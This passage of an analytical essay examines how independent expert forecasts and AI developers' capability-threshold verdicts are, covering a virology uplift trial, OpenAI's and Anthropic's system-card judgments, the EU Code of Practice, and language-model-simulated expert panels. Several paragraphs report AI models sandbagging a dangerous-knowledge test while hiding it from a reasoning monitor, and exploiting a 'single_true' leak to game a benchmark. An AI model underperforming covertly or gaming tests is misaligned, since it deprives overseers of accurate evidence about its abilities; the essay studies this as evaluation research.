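| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Parry and colleagues place the biosecurity experts between the superforecasters and the virologists on both questions. Nobody on the panel could have adjusted a forecast to match the result, so we can treat the errors as genuine forecasting errors.

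The forecasts for people using AI were too far off for chance to explain. If the true success rate had been 27%, about 21 of the 77 participants should have succeeded, and the chance of four or fewer succeeding would have been less than one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, that chance would have been less than one in 200. The panel's forecast for people without AI was much more consistent with the results. At a true rate of 12%, the chance of five or fewer successes among 76 participants would be about one in eleven.

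The forecasts may have been off by slightly more than the table shows. After the trial, but before they knew which participants had used AI, the researchers lowered the amount of virus required for success. If the forecasters had the original requirement in mind, the success rates they were trying to predict could only have been the same as or lower than the rates under the new requirement.

### What did the forecasters get wrong?

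Parry and colleagues conclude that the models were less useful than expected. The difference in success rates supports this, since the panel expected AI to add 15 percentage points and it added none. But so few people in either group succeeded that the trial gives only a rough estimate of the ratio between the two rates. Hong and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so a count of four against five would not be very surprising whether AI had cut a beginner's chances to about a quarter or more than doubled them. All the predicted ratios in the table lie inside this interval.

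Much of the panel's error may therefore have come from misjudging how hard the work is, with or without AI. Suppose a forecaster correctly believed that AI doubles a beginner's chance of success, but thought that 12% of beginners would succeed without it when the true rate was 5%. They would have predicted 24% with AI instead of 10%, a 14-point error unrelated to their opinion of AI.

Some results also suggested that AI helped somewhat. Of the people using AI, 68.8% completed the cell-culture task, compared with 55.3% of the others, although chance could explain that difference (P = 0.059). For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of AI users than of the others reached the step. A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose that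 analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison. They also calculated that, because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks.

The virologists look better by this measure. Their forecasts were furthest from both success rates, but the ratio between their two medians, 1.3, is the closest in the table to the trial's result and equals the pooled model's estimate for the core tasks. The ratio is low partly because someone who expects 30% of beginners to succeed unaided has less room to predict a large multiple, and the ratio of two medians need not be the ratio any one virologist had in mind. Still, it would be hasty to conclude that knowledge of virology makes people worse at judging uplift. The comparison is also noisy, with only 17 virologists. Parry and colleagues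 found no statistically significant differences between the groups of forecasters, although the superforecasters came out lowest and the virologists highest in more than three-quarters of the resampled panels.

Everyone in the table, including the people who designed the trial, erred in the same direction, so sealing a result from a panel may not make its members independent of one another. They had all seen the same year of impressive benchmark scores, and a shared impression that AI was becoming an excellent laboratory tutor could have raised every forecast. Benchmarks can't be the whole explanation, because most forecasters also overestimated how well beginners would do without AI, which benchmarks don't measure. Hong and colleagues mention another possible explanation, a tendency to overestimate the effects of treatments that also appears in forecasts of social-science experiments.

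Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with it came to think it was helping them less. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. The forecasters were in the same position as the participants who never tried the models, and they also guessed that AI would help.

### From the trial to an epidemic

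Active Site wanted to know in advance what the results would mean for biosecurity, so it asked the institute to record how different results would change forecasts of an outbreak. The institute asked the panel to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models but the same design, tasks and number of participants. If 25% of people with AI and 5% of people without it completed the core tasks, the panel's median probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.7%, compared with a baseline of 0.3%. If half the participants succeeded, it was 1.3%. If 5% did, it stayed at 0.3%.

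Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, this time knowing the real results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also looked at the 15 people who had been most accurate across twelve questions about the trial, ten of them superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. Six lowered their estimate, eight left it unchanged and one raised it, and the group's median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

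The trial produced a success rate of about 5%. The panel had forecast 0.3% for that case, and its median ended a little lower, at 0.2%. The panel appears to have done roughly what it said it would, but several things make this a weak test of whether people revise their forecasts as they said they would.

The hypothetical results were for a trial in 2026, but the real trial took place in 2025. A low success rate with 2026 models would be more reassuring about 2028 than the same rate with models a year older. Parry and colleagues also do not make clear whether the published estimates for the hypothetical trials come from the first survey or the second. If they come from the second, the forecasters already knew how the 2025 trial had turned out, so their estimates would not be commitments made before seeing that result.

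The median forecasts are also hard to reconcile with one another. Before the results, the median forecaster expected 27% of people with AI to succeed. The panel put the risk of an outbreak at 0.7% if about 25% succeeded, so someone who expected that result should have started near 0.7% and lowered their estimate substantially after seeing the results. The panel started at 0.3% and fell to 0.2%. Some of the mismatch may arise because the 25% scenario assumes that only 5% succeed without AI, whereas the panel expected 12%. The medians may also come from different people. But many forecasters may have estimated the outbreak risk without considering what they had just predicted about the trial. If so, their small revision is better explained by a starting estimate that left out those predictions than by the strength of the evidence.

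The 30 people who did not change their minds may have had good reasons. Those who expected few successes learned little. Others may think that anyone capable of starting an epidemic would already have laboratory training, so how beginners perform hardly matters. The panel did revise its forecasts of how many novices could carry out a complete virus-making procedure, and by noticeably more than its forecasts of an outbreak, which makes sense because many other things have to happen between making a virus and killing 100,000 people. To find out whether individuals updated as they had said they would, one would have to compare each person's later estimate with the one they had said they would give. The published medians can't show this, because they could stay the same even if half the panel moved too far and the other half moved the wrong way.

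We also can't attribute the whole change to the trial, because the forecasters saw one another's predictions and three months of other news before they answered again. The institute had no second panel that answered twice without learning the results. The nine people who raised their estimates may have been reacting to a new model, a colleague's argument, or the trial's evidence that AI helped people get further through the intermediate steps.

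### Agreement after the reveal

The estimates of outbreak risk were much closer together in the second survey than in the first, where the middle half ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Parry and colleagues attribute the convergence to the trial's results and the forecasters' access to each other's predictions.

The change was clearest in a question about the trial itself. After learning the results, the forecasters predicted what share of people with AI would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026. The median was 7%, and the middle half of the answers lay between 6% and 7.5%. These guesses were closer together than the results of two repetitions of the trial would probably be. Even if the true success rate were exactly 7%, chance would typically move the result for a group of 77 people by about three percentage points.

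The 65 people in the second survey had good reason to agree, since they had all just seen a result of 5.2%. Most of them repeated that result with a small allowance for better models. Counting their agreement as further support for a success rate of about 7% would repeat the mistake in the earlier example, where five experts had read one test result. The 77 people in the first survey drew on different knowledge and disagreed. Their forecasts were less accurate but contained more information that was new to a reader of the trial.

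A forecast can therefore be independent of the results and still be wrong. The virologists' prediction that 40% would succeed was sealed, so it could count as evidence separate from the trial, but it would have badly misled anyone who relied on it. The first panel's forecast that AI would not match the virologists until after 2030 was also sealed and wrong. An analyst who knew that a panel tended to predict too much could still use its forecasts by correcting for that tendency. Estimating the correction takes a record of many sealed forecasts and their outcomes, and four medians and one trial are not enough.

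The surveys reliably measure how surprising the results were. The sealed forecasts show that most of the panel, and the researchers themselves, had not expected beginners to struggle. Without that record, hindsight bias might lead people to claim they had known it all along.

### Supposing a result and learning it

Suppose an expert in the first survey had said they would forecast 1.5% if a model matched the virologists, but answered 0.4% when asked again in the spring of 2026. This would not necessarily be a failure to update, because the expert might have learned about the trial in the meantime. Participants in the trial could use several models, including o3, which had met the survey's condition, and those who used the models did not complete the core tasks more often than people without AI.

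This would be a fair reply, because the question asked the experts to suppose only that a model matched virologists on the test, and they later learned something else as well. Their 1.5% forecast had to cover every way in which a model might come to match virologists. In an invented example, an expert might think such a model is equally likely to be a real help in the laboratory, with a risk of 2.7%, or to be good only at written questions, with a risk of 0.3%, which averages to 1.5%. If the expert later learns that the model is good only at written questions, they should return to 0.3%, and this would be fully consistent with their original forecast.

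The promise concerned P(E | C), but an expert who learns of a result usually learns other facts, N, at the same time. Their new probability should then be P(E | C, N), which equals P(E | C) only if N makes no difference to the probability of E once C is known.

Such facts can also push the estimate up. An expert who expected a model to match the virologists in 2033, and finds that one did so in 2025, has learned that they misjudged the speed of progress in general. They might now expect other dangerous abilities sooner as well. In principle, the question already covered this, because it placed the result early in 2026, and an expert who imagined that carefully would also have imagined faster progress in AI overall. In practice, people can easily imagine one result without changing their other expectations, but this is harder when the result is real and surprises them.

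This defence is always available, because something else will have happened by the time anyone asks the expert again, and an expert who simply dislikes the implications of their own forecast can point to it. The defence is more convincing when the expert names the other fact and can show why it bears on the risk. The Active Site trial meets this standard fairly well for a promise about virology scores, since it was an open question when the experts made the promise whether such scores help beginners in a laboratory. But the trial does not justify a return all the way to the baseline, because it had so few successes that it leaves room for a good deal of uplift.

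Comparing the two surveys gives another reason to doubt the first panel's forecast. That panel thought a high score on a written test would multiply the risk by five. The second panel thought a fivefold difference in success at real laboratory work would roughly double it, although laboratory work is surely closer to the danger than a written test is. The two multipliers are not strictly comparable, because the panels had different members and the second may have answered some questions after the trial had made it more sceptical. But if the second panel was roughly right about laboratory work, the first probably gave the written test too much weight.

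### Worried experts and sceptics

Promises of this kind are most useful when two people disagree about a danger and want to know what would settle it. In an earlier project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposed views on whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried participants ended with a median forecast of 20% and the sceptics with 0.12%. In what is called an adversarial collaboration, the two sides worked together to find questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

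Neither side moved much towards the other during the project. By the participants' estimates, the answer to even one of their best questions would on average close only about one percentage point of the roughly twenty-point gap.

The formula used above for the virology test helps to explain why one finding settles so little. An expert's present estimate must equal the average of what they would believe after each possible answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. Suppose, using invented figures, that a sceptic puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1%, gives a dangerous finding a 5% chance, and would go up to 1% if it occurred. If evaluators find nothing, the sceptic must fall to about 0.05%. A worried expert starts at 20%, gives the same finding a 40% chance, and would go up to 26%. Without the finding, this expert must fall to 16%. If evaluators do find the ability, the sceptic's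 estimate is multiplied by ten and the worried expert's by only 1.3, yet the gap between them grows from about 20 percentage points to 25. If evaluators find nothing, the gap shrinks to about 16 points.

A dangerous-capability result can therefore raise both sides' estimates of the risk and still leave them further apart in percentage points, though closer on the log-odds scale. Whether that counts as progress depends on the decision being made. A government that would act at a risk of 0.5% would care a great deal about the sceptic's change of mind and very little about the remaining 25-point disagreement.

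The sceptics' promise is also useful because they made it before seeing the result. Once evaluators have announced a finding, a sceptic can always decide that the test was too easy or the definition too loose. A sceptic who gave a number beforehand can still do this, but has to explain what has changed. For a question about the year 2100, the earlier number is the only check available for a long time, because nobody will soon learn which side was right about the catastrophe itself.

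### A result published during a survey

In 2026 the institute's expert panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR published a new record on 8 May, while the survey was still open.

Participants who answered before 8 May could not have seen METR's new record, but those who answered later may have, and their forecasts would then partly repeat it. Averaging all the answers would mix forecasts made without the result and forecasts that may have drawn on it. If the record was higher than people expected, the late answers would make the panel look better at forecasting than it was, and an analyst who used the panel's median as a prior for the record would count part of it twice. An analyst could separate the two groups by response date, but this would misclassify late respondents who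 never looked at METR's figures. Comparing answers given just before and just after 8 May could also indicate how strongly the panel reacts to a new score, provided that early and late respondents are otherwise similar.

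## How independent are AI developers' own threshold decisions?

When a developer decides whether its own model has crossed a capability threshold, the people deciding have usually seen all the test results. Their verdict is supposed to follow from the tests, so it can't be independent of them. But it may still reflect something the scores leave out, and the developer may have settled parts of the decision before seeing the scores.

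### How OpenAI reached its verdict on Astra

The first public sign was OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a statement published on 7 August. The night before, the company had concluded from expert assessments and the previous few days' internal tests that it could not rule out the Critical level. Government agencies and outside safety organisations had yet to do their testing. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still called the evidence preliminary. The verdict followed on 1 September, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gave the detailed results on 3 September.

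OpenAI was judging its own model. In the card, OpenAI describes how its Safety Advisory Group helped decide whether the safeguards were good enough for release, but it presents the capability judgment simply as its own.

The experts contributed mainly by watching the model work. OpenAI's own specialists supervised Astra's long attempts to break into real software. They could keep the runs safe and check the findings, but they could not give Astra ideas or steer its research. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours. The experts then realised that this build lacked some of the protections in the official release, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. If OpenAI had recorded only success or failure, the first break-in would have been mistaken for a compromise of a fully protected browser.

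OpenAI also looked at how Astra had earned its perfect score on ExploitBench. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one from memory and used that to take control. Such recall can inflate a score, which is why the later test used newer flaws. A poor score on that test would have weakened the case for alarm. This reduces the usual worry about adding a test after seeing a result, which is that testers can keep going until they get the answer they want.

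The outside evidence on cyber capability came from Irregular, a security company. In its largest set of tests, which uses real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven "Elite" challenges.

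Irregular's results fit poorly with the verdict, because the definition of Critical is about hardened targets. They don't refute it, since OpenAI's experts did see attacks on such targets succeed, and Irregular may have given the model less time or different tools. But the definition refers to *many* systems, OpenAI has published only two examples, and Irregular's results don't add the missing evidence. OpenAI also withholds the names of the products it tested, with good reason, because they may still be vulnerable.

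OpenAI did not publish a probability, before or after the tests, that Astra would meet the definition. It also did not specify in the card what score on any of the cyber benchmarks would have counted as a sign of Critical capability.

### Judgement within fixed cut-offs

OpenAI does publish such scores for biology. It treats a model as High if the model could meaningfully help novices create a known biological or chemical threat. It looks for this ability with four tests of laboratory knowledge. Because Astra refuses to answer some questions as too dangerous, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a success.

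| Test | Cut-off | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Astra's unadjusted scores pass two of the four tests. It passes a third, on tacit knowledge, only if refusals count as successes. OpenAI suspects that two of those three tests are saturated, or nearly so, and may retire them. Even with published cut-offs, OpenAI still had to decide how to count refusals and how much weight to give saturated tests. It cautiously treats Astra as High, but accepts that further laboratory trials could change this conclusion.

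For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI has introduced three tests, with provisional cut-offs informed by internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. In one, the model predicts how mutations change the function of a human protein, and a perfect prediction scores 1. The cut-off was 0.60, and Astra's best score was 0.40.

OpenAI does not say whether the 14 experts answered before any model had taken the tests. If they did, 0.60 reflects what they thought would be worrying, uninfluenced by what models could do. If they knew that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 0.30, they may have unintentionally chosen a number comfortably above it, and that number would then depend partly on the test results.

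### Comparing each model with the last

In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September 2026, Anthropic treats the model as able to help people make known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) but not novel ones (CB-2). It also considers the model far from able to replace its research staff. By its internal measures, AI has not doubled the pace of development for a sustained period.

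These verdicts rely heavily on comparisons with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. In biology, Opus 5.5 differed from it only modestly and shared several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2. In AI research, Opus 5.5 performed as well as Mythos 5.1 or slightly better.

Comparing a new model with an earlier one is a strong argument when the new model is weaker. In June, Anthropic (2026) placed Claude Sonnet 5 below the AI research threshold because it had done worse than Mythos 5 on every automated test. If Mythos 5 was in fact below the threshold and the tests measure the relevant ability, Sonnet 5 must be below it too. The argument is weaker for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic judged comparable to Mythos 5, and weaker still for a model slightly ahead of the one it is compared with. A series of small improvements can cross a threshold even if each model looks much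 like the one before. Any error about the earlier model also carries over to every model compared with it, so verdicts reached this way are not independent of one another.

*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the evidence on the reference model, Mythos 5.1, concludes that Anthropic's CB-2 verdict depended mostly on red-teaming. In red-teaming, people try to get dangerous help from a model and assess what it gives them. Mythos 5.1 failed to offer strategic judgement, expert-level ideas or well-calibrated technical advice. Evaluators can learn a good deal from such observations that a benchmark score doesn't show. But the observations are expensive to collect, which gives a developer a reason to reuse them when the next model looks similar.

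Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two outside evaluators, Frontier Design and METR. METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days, under an unpaid agreement, and tested it on five tasks. One was a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR wanted to know whether Opus 5.5 would now dramatically speed up Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so while the model was in development. METR drafted its summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final version.

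Anthropic describes METR's findings as consistent with its own verdict on AI research. How strongly they support that verdict depends on how likely a ten-day test would have been to produce inconsistent findings if the verdict had been wrong. METR calls its evaluation preliminary and did not set out to verify whether the model had crossed any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. Its findings are some evidence for Anthropic's verdict, but weaker evidence than a second verdict on the same question would have been.

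### Asking the staff

By early 2026, Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of its tests of autonomous work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that Anthropic then relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. From this, the company concluded that Opus 4.6 and all less capable Anthropic models posed very little risk of automating research and development in any field.

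The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, with better tools built around it. Anthropic reported in the model's system card that none of the 16 respondents said it could. But five had at first answered that this was likely or already possible. Some of the five had also given answers that seemed to contradict that view, for example that the model couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection.

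Checking answers that didn't fit together was reasonable, but Anthropic described no similar check on the other 11. Questioning only the people who said yes can only lower the number of yeses. Some of the 11 may have set too demanding a threshold, or might have become more optimistic on reflection. The five also knew that their employer was asking them to reconsider an answer that would have made it harder to release a product. Even if everyone acted in good faith, this was a poor way to find out what 16 people thought. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, accepted the decision to release the model but thought that Anthropic's process for such decisions was breaking down.

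The sample is small too. Even if the 16 had been chosen at random from the staff and none had thought the model could do the job, up to about 17% of all staff could still have thought so (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval). The initial count was five out of 16, or 31%. The 16 also worked at the same company with the same model, so their errors were probably correlated.

In its account, Anthropic does not say whether the 16 respondents had seen the benchmark scores. This may not have mattered much, because the company turned to the survey when the tests could no longer settle the question. Respondents who knew the scores would still have had to rely mainly on their experience of working with the model. The survey may therefore have been less dependent on test results than most expert judgements about AI. The respondents depended instead on their shared experience and on an employer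 with an interest in the answer.

### What the European Union asks for

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary guide to meeting AI developers' obligations under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Signatories whose models pose "systemic" risks must define tiers of risk and estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest tier that any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution. They must explain their assumptions and uncertainties, and they may consider surveys, aggregate forecasts and estimates made with other companies.

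An estimate made before a model exists would later show whether the verdict on that model surprised its developer. But the Code allows people who have seen early test results to make the estimate, and a developer may revise it as more results come in. A date is also less useful than a probability for a particular model, because a company that expects to reach the next tier in 2028 hasn't said how likely it thinks this autumn's model is to reach it. Outsiders may never see the estimate, because developers may publish only a summary of the document that contains it.

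The Code also requires qualified independent evaluators to test models, in addition to the developer's own tests. A developer is exempt if its model is about as safe as, or safer than, one already assessed, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. "Independent" here again means free of the developer's influence, so an evaluator could meet the requirement after reading all of the developer's results.

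### Informed judgement or fixed rules?

There is a good case for letting insiders decide after they have seen everything. You can't tell from a score that a browser lacked its usual protections. OpenAI's staff also found a leak in an older biology test, which asked models to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target, when they examined how models had approached it. Early versions of the model had worked out that each question had exactly one right answer from the name of a setting in the test environment, which contained the phrase "single_true". A rule applied automatically to the scores would not have accounted for this.

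Low scores need this scrutiny too. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught it less than 11% of the time, and OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that underperformed covertly. People who have used a model for months on real work might notice abilities that its score did not reflect, although a model that hid its abilities from testers might also hide them from users.

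A developer's threshold decision doesn't have to provide evidence beyond the test scores, as long as readers who accept the decision don't also count the published scores as separate evidence.

But insiders also have a stake in the answer, and once they know a result, they can easily find reasons to discount it. Some of those reasons may be good. For example, a test that every new model passes is no longer informative, and a developer is right to drop it. But if developers drop each test once models pass it, the remaining tests will always be ones that models still fail, and the threshold can keep moving further away even though each decision looks sensible.

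Losing a test should cause concern when the developer still judges that the threshold has not been crossed. OpenAI has retired the tests it used to assess High cyber capability, but it was already treating its models as High, so retiring them did not let it avoid any safeguards. Anthropic's autonomy tests became saturated while it still judged that the threshold had not been crossed. Passing them didn't prove that a model could replace a researcher, but it removed the best evidence that the model could not, and Anthropic relied on the opinions of 16 employees to support its judgment. A rule made in advance about what would follow if the tests became useless would have been valuable.

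Expectations written down after the evidence is in are a poor substitute for expectations recorded beforehand. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) presents its "prior expectations" about sabotage by AI models first, then its test findings. The expectations draw on experience with earlier models, the incentives that training creates, and the difficulty of producing a model with hidden aims. These are substantive reasons, and outsiders can assess them without looking at the latest results. But the company published its expectations together with the findings, so readers can't tell whether it would have stated them as confidently if the findings had been bad.

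A developer that fixes a cut-off in advance still has to use judgement, as the biology tests show, but it makes the most important judgement before anyone knows which answer will suit them. It can overrule the cut-off later, but outsiders can see that it has, and it has to explain why.

### When outsiders treat a verdict as evidence

People outside the companies have little information, so a developer's decision can greatly influence their forecasts. For example, some panelists took Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview from general release as a sign that the model had reached a dangerous threshold.

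They had some reason to. A company gives up revenue when it holds back a product, and it knows things that it does not publish. But withholding a model is a decision, and decisions depend on costs as well as probabilities. Suppose that unnecessary safeguards cost a developer *C*, and that failing to protect a dangerous model costs *L*. The developer should act as though the model is dangerous when the probability *p* that it is dangerous satisfies

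p > C / (C + L)

If the second mistake is 19 times as bad as the first, the developer should act at any probability above 5%. A reader who knows only that it acted can infer that the developer's estimate was above 5%, but not that the model is dangerous. OpenAI's statement in August that it could not rule out the Critical level should be read the same way. The statement was a reason to take precautions, but it was a much weaker claim than the September verdict, because it would have been fair at a probability of 10% or of 60%.

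A company might also withhold a model because it is expensive to run, because safeguards against misuse are not ready, or because it wants to give defenders a head start. Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected partners for defensive security work, and concluded at the time that the model did not cross the company's threshold for automating AI research. A panelist who inferred from the restricted release that the model had crossed that threshold would have contradicted Anthropic's conclusion.

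The information in a verdict also overlaps with published scores. If a forecaster has already read the Astra card in detail, OpenAI's decision to call the model Critical should raise their estimate further only to the extent that it reflects unpublished information, such as which products Astra attacked. There may be a lot of that information, but outsiders cannot measure it.

The wording of the forecast matters too. OpenAI's announcement settles a forecast about whether a developer will announce a model at the Critical level by the end of 2026, whether or not OpenAI's assessment was correct, but it is only evidence for a forecast about whether a model can attack many hardened systems without help. A panel that had correctly predicted the announcement would have shown that it understood OpenAI, which is a different skill from judging what models can do.

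Forecasters can also influence developers. Under the EU Code, a developer estimating when it will reach the next tier may consult surveys and aggregate forecasts. If the people surveyed raised their estimates because another developer had declared its model dangerous, the forecasts already reflect that declaration. A company that considers both the rival's declaration and the survey may then treat them as two separate reasons to expect the next tier soon, even though much of the survey result is based on the declaration.

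## Can language models replace experts who have seen the results?

Experts cannot forget a test result they have seen, but an organiser can control what goes into a language model's prompt. The organiser can ask the same question with a score, with a different score and with no score, starting a new conversation each time so that no answer affects the next. A rerun of SaferAI's Cybench pilot with simulated experts cost only $1.69 and took five minutes. If simulated panels were as good as human ones, they might supply the uninformed prior that experts can no longer give once they have read the results.

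### Filling in a missing score

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) had one language model play a whole panel of experts. They gave each of five copies a persona, such as a malware analyst from an anti-virus laboratory or a former intelligence officer. The five copies followed the Delphi method, with another copy as the mediator, and the panel's answer was the average of their final estimates. Most of the tests used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

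Nobody knows the true chance that a cyberattack will succeed, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested the method on known benchmark scores. In a leave-one-out test, they removed one score from a table and asked the panel to estimate it from the rest. They did this for 20 AI systems on Cybench and for 23 on CyberGym, which tests whether a system can trigger known flaws in open-source software. For BountyBench, the table had ten systems with three scores each, for detecting, exploiting and patching flaws.

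They also varied the information they gave the panel. In the first condition, they gave it only numbers, with the systems and the benchmark anonymized. In two others, they identified either the benchmark or the systems, and in the last they identified both. The correlation between predicted and actual scores rose from −0.22 in the first condition to 0.97 in the last on Cybench, and from −0.40 to 0.92 on CyberGym. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions rose and fell exactly in line with the actual scores.

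A correlation of −0.22 is roughly what someone who knows nothing about the missing system would get in this test, so the negative figures are less bad than they look. That person would guess something near the average of the other systems. The others average 24.7% without Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 93% on Cybench, and 29.3% without Llama 3 70B, which scored 5%. They would therefore give the best system a lower estimate than the worst one. Always guessing the average of the others gives a correlation of exactly −1.

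On BountyBench, the correlation was about 0.82 even when everything was anonymous, because the panel could see from the numbers that systems patch far more flaws than they detect. Averaging the other systems' scores on the same type of task gave a correlation of 0.79. A high correlation on BountyBench is therefore weaker evidence of the panel's knowledge of AI.

### What the names contribute

Most of the improvement on Cybench came from giving the panel the names of the systems, so its forecasts may not be independent of the results. A model that predicts a high score for Claude Opus 4.6 may have been trained on text that includes the score. It may also have inferred from the name that the system is newer than Claude Opus 4.5, whose 82% is in the table. Removing the names rules out both, so the panel's forecast can't depend on the hidden score, but it is then about as useful as the forecast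 of an expert who always predicts 30%.

The names also came with descriptions, which software had generated from developers' documents and publications about the benchmarks. Some descriptions contain clues to the answer. The one for Claude 4 Opus mentions its "higher success rate", and the one for Gemini 1.5 Pro mentions its "lower success". Part of the gain on Cybench may therefore come from clues in the prompt, but not all of it can, because four systems had no description, including the two with the highest scores.

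Lorenz and Fritz tested for memorised results in two ways. First, they asked each model to state the Cybench scores from the systems' names alone. GPT-5.1 was wrong by 18.9 percentage points on average and Opus 4.1 by 13.4, compared with 4.5 and 4.9 when shown the rest of the table. Guessing the true average of 28% for every system would give an error of 19 points, so GPT-5.1 apparently had memorised nothing useful. Opus 4.1 did somewhat better, through either memory or sensible guesses from the names. Second, they looked only at results published after each model's supposed training cutoff. The average error rose to 5.3 points for GPT-5.1 and 6.7 for Opus 4.1, but these increases could be due to chance.

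So predictions were poor with only names or only scores, but good with both. The model probably uses the names to rank the systems roughly and the other scores to estimate what a given rank is worth. In one published rationale, it reasons this way, placing GPT-4o below Claude 4.1 Opus (38%) and above o3-mini (22.5%) and settling on about 30%. Lorenz and Fritz offer this as an example of substantive reasoning, but in their data GPT-4o scored 12.5%. Given only anonymous scores, the same persona had predicted 32.5%, apparently for the same system. The mistake is at least some evidence against memorisation, since GPT-4o's score had been public since 2024.

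These tests support using the panels to forecast scores. They give much weaker support for using the panels to judge thresholds, because a panel that fills gaps in a Cybench table is predicting Cybench scores, which reflect any flaws in Cybench as a measure of danger. The panel's assessment of a new system would also depend on the old systems' scores, even if nobody had tested the new one yet.

### Why a training cutoff does not guarantee ignorance

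A language model's training data may include material from after its published cutoff date, though researchers often assume it doesn't. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that the date is a guideline. Developers publish it to warn users when a model's knowledge becomes unreliable, and it may not cover data from later stages of training. One version of GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, denied knowing of any specific meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it described their meeting on 15 November. This shows that a model's denial is weak evidence of ignorance, though it doesn't prove that later data leaked into training, because newspapers in October had discussed a possible visit and the model could have guessed the date.

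The release date is a safer limit than the stated cutoff, since a model whose weights are fixed can't have trained on anything published after it came out. By that standard, Lorenz and Fritz's tests are more open to contamination than they claim. BountyBench and CyberGym appeared in May and June 2025, after the stated cutoffs of both main models but before the models were released in August and November. The report on SaferAI's Cybench pilot, which they used for a comparison with human experts, had been public since March.

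Llama 4 Maverick, another of the models they tried, does meet the stricter standard, because Meta released it in April 2025, before BountyBench or CyberGym appeared. Its typical error, calculated from the published accuracy scores, was about 9 points on BountyBench and 10 on CyberGym, compared with 7 or 8 for the four other models. Memorised results therefore can't account for much of the accuracy on these two benchmarks. On Cybench, Llama's typical error was about 17 points, compared with 5 to 7 for the others. Eight of the 20 systems there were newer than Llama, and four of those had no description, so Llama may not have recognised their names. A model released too early to have seen recent results will probably also lack information about recent systems.

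Models can also copy people's forecasts. Paleka and colleagues mention a public betting site where people have been discussing since May 2023 whether AI will win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A model that has read the page can match the crowd's forecast by repeating it. If a model's training data includes developers' safety reports and specialists' comments, it also includes their opinions of the systems being assessed, so the model's agreement with a specialist may be circular.

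A search engine can also expose the model to later information, even when results are restricted to older pages. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020, and pages on American politics ranked high, although the date became politically important only in 2021. The search engine uses later data to rank old pages. Another page, supposedly from January 2024, highlighted a Nobel Prize announced that October.

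A language model can sometimes deduce the answer from the choice of question alone. Suppose that in 2026 an organiser asks a language model to imagine that it is 2025 and predict whether any developer will announce a model at the Critical level by 2030. If the language model knows that the organiser can already mark its answer, it can deduce that the answer is yes, because nobody could confirm a no before 2030. By Paleka and colleagues' count, a language model could answer at least 3.8% of the questions in one set of forecasting tests this way, and at least 10% in another.

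Another experiment in *Scalable Delphi* shows how a model can count evidence twice when the same evidence is in its training data and its prompt. Lorenz and Fritz used GPT-5.1 to repeat a 2019 survey in which scientists had estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea level. When they added measurements made since 2018 to the prompt, the model's median estimates fell by about 20%. For the year 2300 under high warming, the median fell from 1,178 to 941 millimetres. They present this as a way to update an old survey with new evidence. But GPT-5.1's training data ran to 2024, and the Antarctic measurements came from a paper published in 2023, so the first estimates may already have reflected them even though the prompt left them out. If so, adding them to the prompt counted them twice.

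### How close are they to human panels?

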